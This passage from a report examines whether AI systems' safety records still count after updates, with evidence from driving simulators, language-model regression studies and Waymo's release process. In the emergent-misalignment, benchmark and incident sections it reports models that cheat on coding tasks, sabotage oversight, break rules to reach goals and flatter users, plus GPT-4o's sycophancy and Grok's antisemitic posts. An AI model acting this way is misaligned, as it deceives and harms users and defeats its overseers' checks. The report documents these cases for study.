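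Their reasoning works best when most of the system stays the same. In their bug-fix example, version B is identical to version A except that its developers have removed some known defects. Many changes to ordinary code fit that description, but retraining a network changes more than the defects being fixed. Their second example, in which B replaces A and is built to the same specification by better methods, is closer to retraining. One would expect B to be more reliable because better methods usually produce more reliable systems, but B could be an unusually poor result of a good process. Confidence in a retrained driving network or a new chatbot model has to rest mostly on the process, so it should be lower than confidence in a small fix.

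Evidence from the old version may still count for something. A retrained network often shares most of its training data, its structure and its sensors with the old one, so the two probably fail in some of the same situations. Bloomfield and colleagues have doubts about carrying evidence over, but they expect regression tests to show that a retrained system performs as well as the old version, and they suggest releasing it to part of the fleet first. They also consider statistical models that follow the trend in failures from one version to the next. Since such a trend can reverse, they conclude that every version still needs some road testing of its own, which is less than a complete restart. They also warn that keeping the old version can be riskier than replacing it, for example when it has a critical flaw.

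*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) also takes the middle position, but it considers a change in operating conditions rather than software. If a car stays in the same city but the season changes, its old miles become evidence of uncertain relevance. An assessor can still combine them with new miles, and so needs fewer new miles.

### Can an unchanged safety subsystem keep its record?

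In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) recommend separating complex autonomy from simpler safety functions so that engineers can apply existing safety methods to the simpler part. If developers leave such a safety subsystem unchanged, as in the case Zhao and colleagues considered, its safety record might still seem to count even under the strict rule.

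The safety subsystem's record can still count after the driving software changes, but it consists of errors caught, not miles driven. In a hypothetical case, the driving software makes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles, and the subsystem catches all 300 errors over 30 million miles. By the rule of three, it misses at most about 1% of errors, so the car has at most one accident per 10 million miles. If an update makes the driving software err every 20,000 miles and the subsystem still misses no more than 1%, the bound becomes one accident per 2 million miles. The developer can work this out within a few hundred thousand miles, because errors are common enough to count over that distance and accidents are not.

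The 1% figure may not hold after the update, though, because all 300 successes were against the old software's errors. If the new software makes different kinds of errors, the subsystem is working under new conditions, much like Ariane 4's navigation system on Ariane 5. More of the record probably still applies if the subsystem brakes for any solid object ahead, regardless of the driving software's plan, than if it was designed to catch particular known mistakes.

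Adding a subsystem is easier to defend than keeping one while everything else changes. Salako and colleagues show that if a system gains an independent monitor that can only make it act more safely, and nothing else changes, the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed, so its failure rate cannot rise. They still leave a little doubt, because in unlikely cases extra safety equipment has made systems less reliable.

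### Not proven safe, or no evidence of safety?

The strict argument does show that a developer can't apply the old version's confidence bound to the new one. This leaves the new version's safety unproven, but to conclude that there is no evidence for it, critics would also need to show that the old version's good record doesn't make the new version any more likely to be good, which is hard to believe. With no other information, almost anyone would choose an updated version of a car with 200 million good miles over a first release from an unknown company.

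In public debate, evidence that robotaxis were safer over the miles they drove is easy to mistake for proof that they will be safer with next month's software. After Zipper wrote that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the evidence so far suggests they are far safer. Koopman separates past from future safety in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, arguing that even if the figures show that a fleet has been no more dangerous than human drivers, an update with a serious fault could end that.

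Lorenzo Strigini, one of Salako's co-authors, makes a similar point about aircraft. Most types of large airliner have low accident rates, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge whether it will be an exception. Strigini was writing about new types of aircraft, but his reasoning also suggests a use for the record of earlier software versions. If a developer has released 50 versions and none proved much more dangerous than the one before, the rule of three gives a chance of no more than about 6% that the next one will be much more dangerous. This assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones, and that each was in use long enough for a serious fault to show. The sample is now 50 releases instead of millions of miles. That is far too few to prove a very low death rate, but it is still evidence.

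Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume the system never changes, but still values the calculation that counts every old mile in full as a best case. If the record doesn't support a safety claim even when every mile counts, no argument about updates can change that. Waymo's record on deaths, for example, is too short for a statistically significant result even with every version pooled, so there is no proof about deaths for an update to invalidate.

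## How often do updates damage what already worked?

A system's old safety record should count for much after an update only if updates rarely make things worse. Neither side in the dispute over resets has counted how often updates do. Researchers can measure N, the situations that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't, by running both versions on the same cases. This is easy in a simulator or with a list of test questions but nearly impossible on public roads, so most of the evidence comes from simulated cars and language models.

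### A safer controller in a less safe car

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used the CARLA driving simulator to test whether an unchanged safety monitor stays as effective when the driving software changes. The monitor uses no machine learning and brakes when its lidar detects an imminent collision. They saved the controller, the neural network that drives the car, at five stages of its training. Each saved controller, paired with the same monitor, attempted 2,400 trips, covering every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

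Each trip ran without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed it with the monitor switched on and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash. This gave them the number of crashes each controller would cause alone and the share of those that the monitor prevented, which they call its coverage. The crash rate of the whole car depends on both:

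crash rate of the car = crash rate of the controller alone × (1 − coverage)

The table compares the controllers from the second and fifth stages of training, with crash rates per kilometre.

| Traffic | Controller alone | Coverage of the monitor | Whole car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
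| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the extra training made the controller safer on its own but the whole car less safe. With twice as many vehicles, the controller alone crashed 26% less often, but the car crashed 18% more often. Training had mostly removed errors the monitor would have caught anyway. In normal traffic, the crashes the monitor could prevent fell from 0.38 per kilometre to about 0.17, while those it couldn't prevent rose slightly.

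If an engineer had measured the monitor's coverage with the second-stage controller and assumed it would stay the same, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth-stage controller, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. A developer who multiplies a new error rate by an old miss rate to avoid driving millions of miles takes the same risk.

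Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that such reversals can happen, but they don't claim to show how common they are. Their controllers drove very badly, crashing every one to three and a half kilometres without help, and all five came from a single course of training. The reversal in the table also spans three stages. Between neighbouring stages, the controller improved while the car got worse in only one of 16 comparisons. It was more common for the controller itself to get worse. From the second stage to the third, extra training made it crash more often at all four traffic levels.

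### Right answers that turn wrong

For language models, researchers count N directly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and "positive flip" for the reverse. Negative flips make up N, and positive flips make up R, the old failures that the update removed.

Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and a new one answers 820. The new model might have kept all 800 right answers and added 20. It might also have lost 60 of the 800 and gained 80 of the other 200. In the second case, P(N) is 6% and P(R) is 8%, and the failure rate falls from 20% to 18%:

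20% − 8% + 6% = 18%

The announced gain would be two points either way. But the new model would be worse for a business whose customers mostly ask questions like the 60 that only the old model got right. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong, here 60 out of 800, or 7.5%.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured this rate for five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download. The table gives the results for the update from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, and the range across all five updates. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, GSM8K and MATH contain math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP test the ability to write short programs.

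| Test | Change in accuracy, Qwen2.5 to 3 | Old right answers | Lost | Negative flip rate | Range over five updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% | 24.7–29.3% |
| GPQA | +4.5 points | 147 | 61 | 41.5% | 29.4–47.2% |
| GSM8K | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% | 2.6–23.6% |
| MATH | +7.5 points | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% | 5.2–55.2% |
| HumanEval | +1.2 points | 125 | 15 | 12.0% | 10.4–25.4% |
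| MBPP | +2.8 points | 296 | 40 | 13.5% | 10.1–14.0% |

Qwen3's gain of 2.1 points on the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions is a net gain of about 63 right answers. Since it lost 365 right answers, it must have gained about 428 new ones. The extreme case in the last column is Mistral's model, which lost more than half of its right answers on MATH after an update, even though its accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

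Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among ten options is right one time in ten, and after an update it will usually get the same question wrong. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) studied the same step from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and reduced this problem by asking each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. A question counted as changed only if its share of right answers moved by more than the models' ordinary variation would explain. By that standard, 15.3% of questions got better, 12.7% got worse and 72% stayed the same. On half of the changed questions, the number of right answers out of ten rose or fell by at least nine.

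Cacioli also shuffled the two models' labels 1,000 times to see how many losses chance could produce. Chance produced as many as 299, and the 254 questions that got worse were within its range. However, if shuffling swaps a question's ten old answers with its ten new ones, it turns a loss into a gain of the same size. The check would then test whether losses outnumbered gains, not whether the individual losses were real. The size of the losses suggests that most were real. Losses also clustered by subject, as Qwen3 gained in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law.

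These models all have only 7 to 9 billion weights, and the leading chatbots are far more capable. The table gives some reason to expect fewer flips from stronger models. Qwen2.5 already solved about nine in ten of the GSM8K problems, and its successor failed very few of those. So a behaviour that the old version got right almost every time may be more likely to survive an update than one it got right by a small margin. But 2.6% is still very high for a safety record, which may have to support a bound of a few failures per million.

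Developers could avoid some negative flips if they could predict which answers an update will make wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer or a large shift in the probabilities behind it, but none worked for every task and every update. They then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy for only one of the three updates they tried it on, because the old model got some of those questions wrong when the new one would have answered them correctly.

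Negative flips can also occur when a system keeps the same model and only its search component changes. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the questions that worked with the old component and fail with its replacement.

### A lost ability or a changed habit?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of two chatbot versions, though its results need careful interpretation. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by asking each whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, which half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

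The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the test had measured a change in the model's behavior, not a loss of ability. Much of the study's data supports them. The prompt told the model to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so and wrote 638 characters on average. In June it skipped the steps, wrote about four characters, and called nearly 99% of the numbers composite. Half the numbers were composite, so a model that always gives that answer scores 50%. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6%, and its lead over the June version shrank from 33 points to 9.

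The distinction between lost ability and changed behavior is less important when deciding whether to use the model, because either way the June version gave worse answers to the same prompt. Changed behavior may be easier to repair, perhaps with a different prompt, but a business first has to notice it. The same update also made GPT-4 less willing to answer sensitive questions, so the model would have looked safer to a developer who tracked only that measure.

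### Do newer models behave more safely?

Fewer researchers have compared successive models on harmful behaviour than on harmless errors, such as wrong answers about prime numbers, and their results are mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests models as agents in 40 scenarios where they could break a rule to reach a goal. It compares models from nine product families with their predecessors. Rule-breaking fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases, 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller changes might be, because there were only 40 scenarios.

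*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures how often attempts to draw out harmful replies succeed, across eight releases from four families. The success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Mistral's Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude was still the least harmful family and Pixtral the most harmful, so a model can get worse and remain safer than a rival that is improving. The rise for GPT came from prompts that included images. Text-only attempts succeeded slightly less often than before, so a developer that tested only text would have concluded that the new models were safer.

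By contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety violations fell steadily across newer Claude and GPT models, and less regularly across Gemini and Qwen models. The studies cover different releases and kinds of harm, so they don't contradict one another, but they make it hard to defend a general claim that newer models are safer or less safe.

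Comparing only the oldest and newest models can also hide damage in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the gap between how often AI-written code works and how often it is also secure. For Chinese models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap narrowed from the first version to the newest but was wider at the middle stage than at the first. This widening appeared only when each model had 50 attempts at a task.

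### Narrow training with broad effects

Critics of carry-over worry most about changes that cause harm far from their intended target. The clearest experimental example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by giving the finished GPT-4o model further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming.

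In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained models on these answers and then asked them 44 unrelated questions. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on the correct answers had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and a developer is more likely to overlook them in its training data.

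An update can do a lot of damage. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong advice. After that training, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned. Nobody could have predicted those failures from the original model's record.

Real updates, though, rarely consist only of bad advice. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), ordinary chat made up half of the training data, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, with 18% bad answers. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the damage from insecure code. When they trained on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become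 generally malicious, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The experiments establish that N can lie far from the subject of a change, but they give little reason to think that it usually does.

A harmless version of the same spread has occurred in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward used to train it unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to replies without that personality. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI removed the reward after a later investigation, but GPT-5.5 had already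 started training and showed the habit too. If the reward had favoured something harmful and harder to notice, the same process could have carried it through several versions.

### Updates that went wrong in use

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

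The update had done well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Even the trial, which provided deployment evidence from the new version itself, did not reveal the problem, because it measured user approval and people often approve of flattery.

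OpenAI had combined several changes in that release, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Other failures began outside the model's weights. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. On 7 July, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to the code around the model brought old instructions back into use. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update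 was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI attributed the behaviour to the prompt and not to the language model. If that is right, the same weights had produced Grok's ordinary replies the day before.

Tools can cause similar problems. A week later, xAI described another fault (quoted in Willison, 2025). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" posts and answered with that name. The company changed the prompts again.

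Three overlapping infrastructure faults lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and September 2025, according to InfoQ's (2025) summary of Anthropic's account. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. The third, a hidden compiler bug, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Dated snapshots did not protect customers from faults like these.

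Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes around the models:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It restored the old setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an idle hour. A bug deleted it again at every later step, so the tool forgot why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
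- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which testers rarely create.

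Five years earlier, a driving release had failed in much the same way. Tesla began sending version 10.3 of its FSD beta to customers in October 2021 and withdrew it within about a day. Musk had already announced a short delay because internal testers had found that it handled some left turns worse than the previous version. The testers missed another fault, which depended on what the car had been doing before the trip. When a car woke from a standby mode, two chips could fail to communicate properly, which could cause false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars and said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

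How long a fault lasted depended a good deal on how visible it was. Grok's posts were public and Tesla drivers could tell when their cars braked for no reason, and those two updates lasted about a day or less. The lower reasoning setting in Claude Code lasted 34 days, although Anthropic had told users about it. Anthropic says its three changes affected different users at different times, which made early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A fault that slightly worsens a small share of conversations can therefore go unnoticed for weeks, while the new version builds up a record of apparently normal use.

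### The missing denominator

Nobody can calculate a failure rate per update from these cases. Developers explain the updates that caused an outcry but have little reason to write about harmless ones, so the number of harmless updates is unknown. The number of harmful updates is also uncertain, because some regressions probably go unnoticed.

GPT-4o comes closest to having a known total number of updates. OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it withdrew one. If those were five independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from under 1% to about 72%. That range is probably biased upwards, since GPT-4o attracts attention because one of its updates failed.

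Comparisons of model generations count improvements as well as regressions, so they can give a rate of regression. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, four of the nine model families got worse. But that figure covers whole new models and one kind of misbehaviour, so it may be a poor guide to a two-week software update. There is even less public evidence for vehicles. The simulation used a controller that could barely drive, and Tesla's 10.3 ran in cars with a human at the wheel, so neither shows how often an update raises a robotaxi's crash rate.

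Developers could supply much of the missing data. Tesla, for example, can see how its cars behaved before and after each build. Anyone using Strigini's argument from a long run of releases without a serious regression would need a record of this kind for every update, including the harmless ones.

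## How do vehicle developers argue that the old record still counts?

Developers are best placed to know how many of their updates did no harm, and some have explained how they use the record of earlier versions when they approve a new one. Waymo has published the most detail. In 2025, Favarò and colleagues set out the company's twelve criteria for deciding whether a release is ready to drive without a human. Waymo still referred readers to these criteria alongside its crash figures in a September post (Waymo, 2026).

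Waymo argues that tests of a new release, together with the record of earlier ones, support a prediction of how the new release will drive, and that experience on the road then confirms or corrects the prediction. It doesn't claim that an update leaves the car unchanged. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company repeats this analysis before it makes a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or changes the vehicle. Presumably Waymo decides for itself which updates are safety-relevant. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) required a readiness decision for any new version, though this may differ from *Safe to Deploy* only in wording.

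### Following one release candidate

Suppose Waymo retrains the software that plans the car's path but keeps the same vehicles and cities. Some of the twelve criteria for the new version concern the engineers' work, such as whether they have analysed hazards, tested the requirements and resolved known bugs. Others concern the driving, including how often the car is likely to crash, block traffic or break traffic rules. A low crash rate isn't enough to pass. For example, driving past a stopped school bus, the fault behind Waymo's 2025 recall, usually causes no collision, but it falls under the criterion for traffic rules.

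One criterion covers emergencies that other people cause. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software against this criterion before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Engineers ran the candidate software and a simulated human driver, sober and watching the road, through more than 13,000 simulated conflicts, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a delivery truck. The software passes if its results in each group of similar conflicts compare well enough with the simulated driver's.

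Because the set of conflicts is fixed, engineers can also compare one release with the next. In one comparison, the new release had more simulated collisions than the old one in a group of conflicts with crossing pedestrians. The old release braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. When engineers compared both with the reference driver, the difference shrank to one collision. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and, since the release still met the pass mark, did no further testing.

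That was probably a sensible decision, but it shows that a release can pass even if it does worse than its predecessor in some kinds of situation. The pass mark is the reference driver's performance, so a release can still pass while beating that driver by less than its predecessor did. Counting the old miles in full requires the stronger claim that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

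Predicted collision risk is the criterion that comes closest to this claim. Waymo estimates how many collisions the candidate release will have per million miles at each level of severity, and compares the estimate with a human benchmark. The estimate combines real and simulated collisions and near-collisions from testing and past operation. Reviewers also compare it with the estimates for earlier releases, look for anything that has become worse, and trace the changes to specific engineering work.

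Many simulated collisions come from test drives in which the human driver took over and engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. These cases can outnumber real collisions. Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) note in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* that Waymo's first large data release, in 2020, covered more than six million miles, most of them with a test driver, and listed 47 collisions, 29 of which were simulated.

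An invented example shows how the sources of evidence might fit together for the retrained planner.

| Evidence | Miles | Collisions | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release, driving without a human | 20 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| Candidate, driving with a test driver | 0.5 million | 1 (simulated) | 2.0 |
| Candidate, replayed on old recordings | 20 million | 14 (simulated) | 0.7 |

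The candidate's one collision in half a million road miles suggests a higher rate, but one collision is too few to mean much. Most analysts would probably predict a rate of 0.7 or 0.8 per million miles. But suppose retraining has actually doubled the rate to 1.6 because the car has picked up a habit that confuses other drivers, and the simulator doesn't reproduce their confusion. The chance of seeing no more than one collision in the test drives would be about 81%, compared with about 94% if the rate were still 0.8. The test drives can therefore hardly distinguish the two cases, and neither the old miles nor the replay would reveal the problem. The prediction is precise mainly because it relies on the old release and the simulator.

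### Which old data may count?

Favarò and colleagues allow data from earlier configurations if Waymo approved them and they remain "behaviorally relevant and in scope". They don't define the phrase. "In scope" presumably means that the old miles involved similar vehicles, roads and uses, and "behaviorally relevant" presumably means that the old software would have acted much as the new software does.

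Read this way, the rule lets a developer keep some parts of the record and drop others, rather than count the same share of all of it. If an update changes only how the car behaves around roadworks, Waymo could exclude the miles near roadworks and keep the rest. The retrained planner is a harder case because it may act slightly differently anywhere. Some reviewers could keep nearly all the old miles because the differences are small, while others could discard nearly all of them because the differences are everywhere, and they couldn't use the published rule to settle the disagreement.

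The choice becomes more important as a company grows. Before launching a driverless service, a developer has to rely on test drives and simulation. Later it can rely more on its driverless record, which comes from earlier versions. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* describes this shift as a matter of maturity and scale, and Favarò and colleagues add that the size of the change also matters. Neither paper contains a formula for weighting each kind of data.

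The 2025 guidelines also contain no targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure, and then on minimum values. Waymo's reviewers weigh the twelve results together and reach a judgement rather than adding them into one number, because nobody can yet express all the risks on a common scale. An outsider therefore can't calculate from the guidelines what share of the old record Waymo counts for a given release.

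The situations that earlier cars met remain a useful part of the old record, even if the old crash rate is weak evidence about the new software. Waymo turns recordings of difficult encounters into tests for later releases, and it replays ordinary drives with the new software in control. Kusano and colleagues write that these replays can reveal situations that the old release handled correctly and the new one doesn't. A replay that finds no such failures is therefore evidence that the new release still handles what the old one did, at least for situations that have already occurred.

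Tests based on old situations don't cover everything a car will meet. Waymo built its tests for San Francisco and central Phoenix partly from those it had used in suburban Chandler, Arizona, and added new ones for crowds, scooters and double-parked trucks. It then reviewed 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which another road user had caused the conflict. The tests didn't cover 106 of them, about a quarter, and many of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Here the operating area had changed, but a new planner can also bring a car into new situations, for example by choosing different gaps in traffic.

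### Who approves a release, and with what limits?

Three groups at Waymo take part in the release decision. Each assessment method has an owner, who recommends targets for it and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, approves the targets and decides whether to release the candidate.

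Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a standard after a disappointing result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event can stop a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened. The staff who review the safety case did not write it. But everyone involved works for Waymo, and the experts who run a test also propose the passing score.

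The board also decides how Waymo may use the release. It can leave out conditions where the evidence is weak, such as denser fog. It can send the release to the fleet in phases, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A city with less predictable weather might get fewer miles at first.

A mileage cap limits the harm from a wrong prediction, since the expected number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. If reviewers think a release could have as many as two crashes per million miles, a cap of 3 million miles keeps the expected number to six or fewer, even if they had hoped for far fewer. A developer that caps a release's mileage can put less weight on the old record, because fewer crashes would result if that record no longer applied.

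### What does the road confirm?

Waymo predicts how safe a release will be, then checks that prediction after deployment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) calls the second stage "continuous confidence growth". Staff watch the fleet, compare its performance with the targets and can restrict the service if something goes wrong. As the fleet drives more miles, its observed performance gradually replaces the prediction.

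This works well for frequent events, such as minor collisions. For outcomes like serious injuries, according to *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, high confidence will come only after a number of years, and by then Waymo will have replaced the release many times. Driving data can therefore confirm that a long series of releases, all approved in much the same way, had few of the most serious crashes in total, but not that any one release was safe in this respect.

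Waymo's argument is therefore largely about its approval process. Favarò and colleagues write that the safety case is meant to show that this process, applied consistently, keeps the car acceptably safe through successive releases. Strigini argues similarly from a long run of releases. If this reasoning holds, the old record still counts after an update as a track record of the people and methods that approved the software, even where the old miles are weak evidence about the new code.

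The argument is weaker when an update is larger than those the process has handled before, or when the process itself changes, as Waymo's does when the company adopts new assessment methods. Failures also weaken the argument. For example, California's regulators say Waymo's corrective action in 2026 did not stop its cars from entering construction zones.

### Does a simulator stay valid when the software changes?

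Both the replay and the predicted collision rate depend on a simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator with one version of the planning software doesn't validate it for the next. Suppose the simulator estimates the old planner's probability of an accident in an hour of real driving to within one in a billion. A new planner then has a one in 100 million probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't model that reaction, its estimate for the new planner is wrong by about ten times the permitted error. The earlier check couldn't have revealed this, because the old planner never did the odd thing.

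The logic is sound, but its importance depends on how rare the odd action is. At 30 miles per hour, once in 100 million hours is once in 3 billion miles. That rate matters for Mobileye's thousandfold safety target, but it would add only 1% to the human death rate that Mobileye assumes. An action that caused a crash every 100,000 miles would probably show up in test drives. The difficult cases are actions that cause crashes too rarely for test drives to reveal but often enough to make the car more dangerous than a human driver.

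Waymo has published some evidence about its simulator. Each time Waymo is about to start driverless operation, it reproduces about 70 of the simulated conflicts on a test track, using the same candidate software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does and if, in most cases, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one. This partly answers Mobileye, since Waymo repeats the check with new software. But the other road users on the track are soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, which can't react to an odd manoeuvre, so the test shows whether the simulator reproduces the car but not whether it reproduces people's reactions to it.

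Kusano and colleagues also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score usually varied by no more than 1.5%. This consistency makes comparisons between releases more reliable, but it doesn't show that the simulator's results are accurate.

Test drives on public roads answer Mobileye's objection better than simulation does, because real people react to the new software. Webb and colleagues consider neither method sufficient alone, so they combine the scale of simulation with the credibility of road driving. How well this works depends on how far the new software drives before approval, and the 2025 guidelines give no minimum distance.

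Waymo's newer tools raise a further difficulty. Waymo explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its driving software, its simulator and its "Critic", a program that looks for poor driving, all derive from one large model. If that model misrepresents how cyclists behave, the car could make a mistake that the simulator doesn't expose and the Critic doesn't flag. Waymo does use a separate layer in the car to check planned paths, but it accepts that no amount of simulation can replace driverless experience, which a new version lacks on its first day.

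Waymo (2026) has since introduced a simulator that generates rare scenes, and describes it as a more rigorous safety benchmark. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Cummings objected to using simulated data both to build and to validate such models, and Koopman asked where the ground truth was. Waymo cited its crash record and unpublished internal benchmarks of realism. The crash record is relevant if the simulator correctly predicted it for each release, but the record alone doesn't show that it did.

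Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, measures its simulator's realism by comparing how its software drives in matching real and simulated situations, and reports a score of 99.7%. Waabi also says that a simulator must be more realistic to provide evidence for a safety case than to catch regressions. Even with a score of 99.7%, there may be rare differences that cause crashes, and by Mobileye's argument Waabi would have to measure realism again after each change to the driving software.

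### How other developers approve a release

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, relies less on a predicted crash rate and more on a list of claims. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) breaks the claim that its trucks are acceptably safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. When a requirement passes its test, engineers update the evidence and close the claim. If it fails, they have to fix the problem or reduce the risk, or a board of senior leaders has to accept the risk. Aurora's release process is meant to keep all the claims closed as the company adds software features and routes.

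With this method, engineers can keep an old claim after an update and replace the evidence for it. For example, they can keep a claim about braking for debris and test the new perception software on recordings of debris that earlier trucks met. Aurora also tracks warning signs, such as the rate of hard braking, and investigates if the rate differs from its past level. A sudden change after an update would suggest that data from the older miles no longer describes the truck well.

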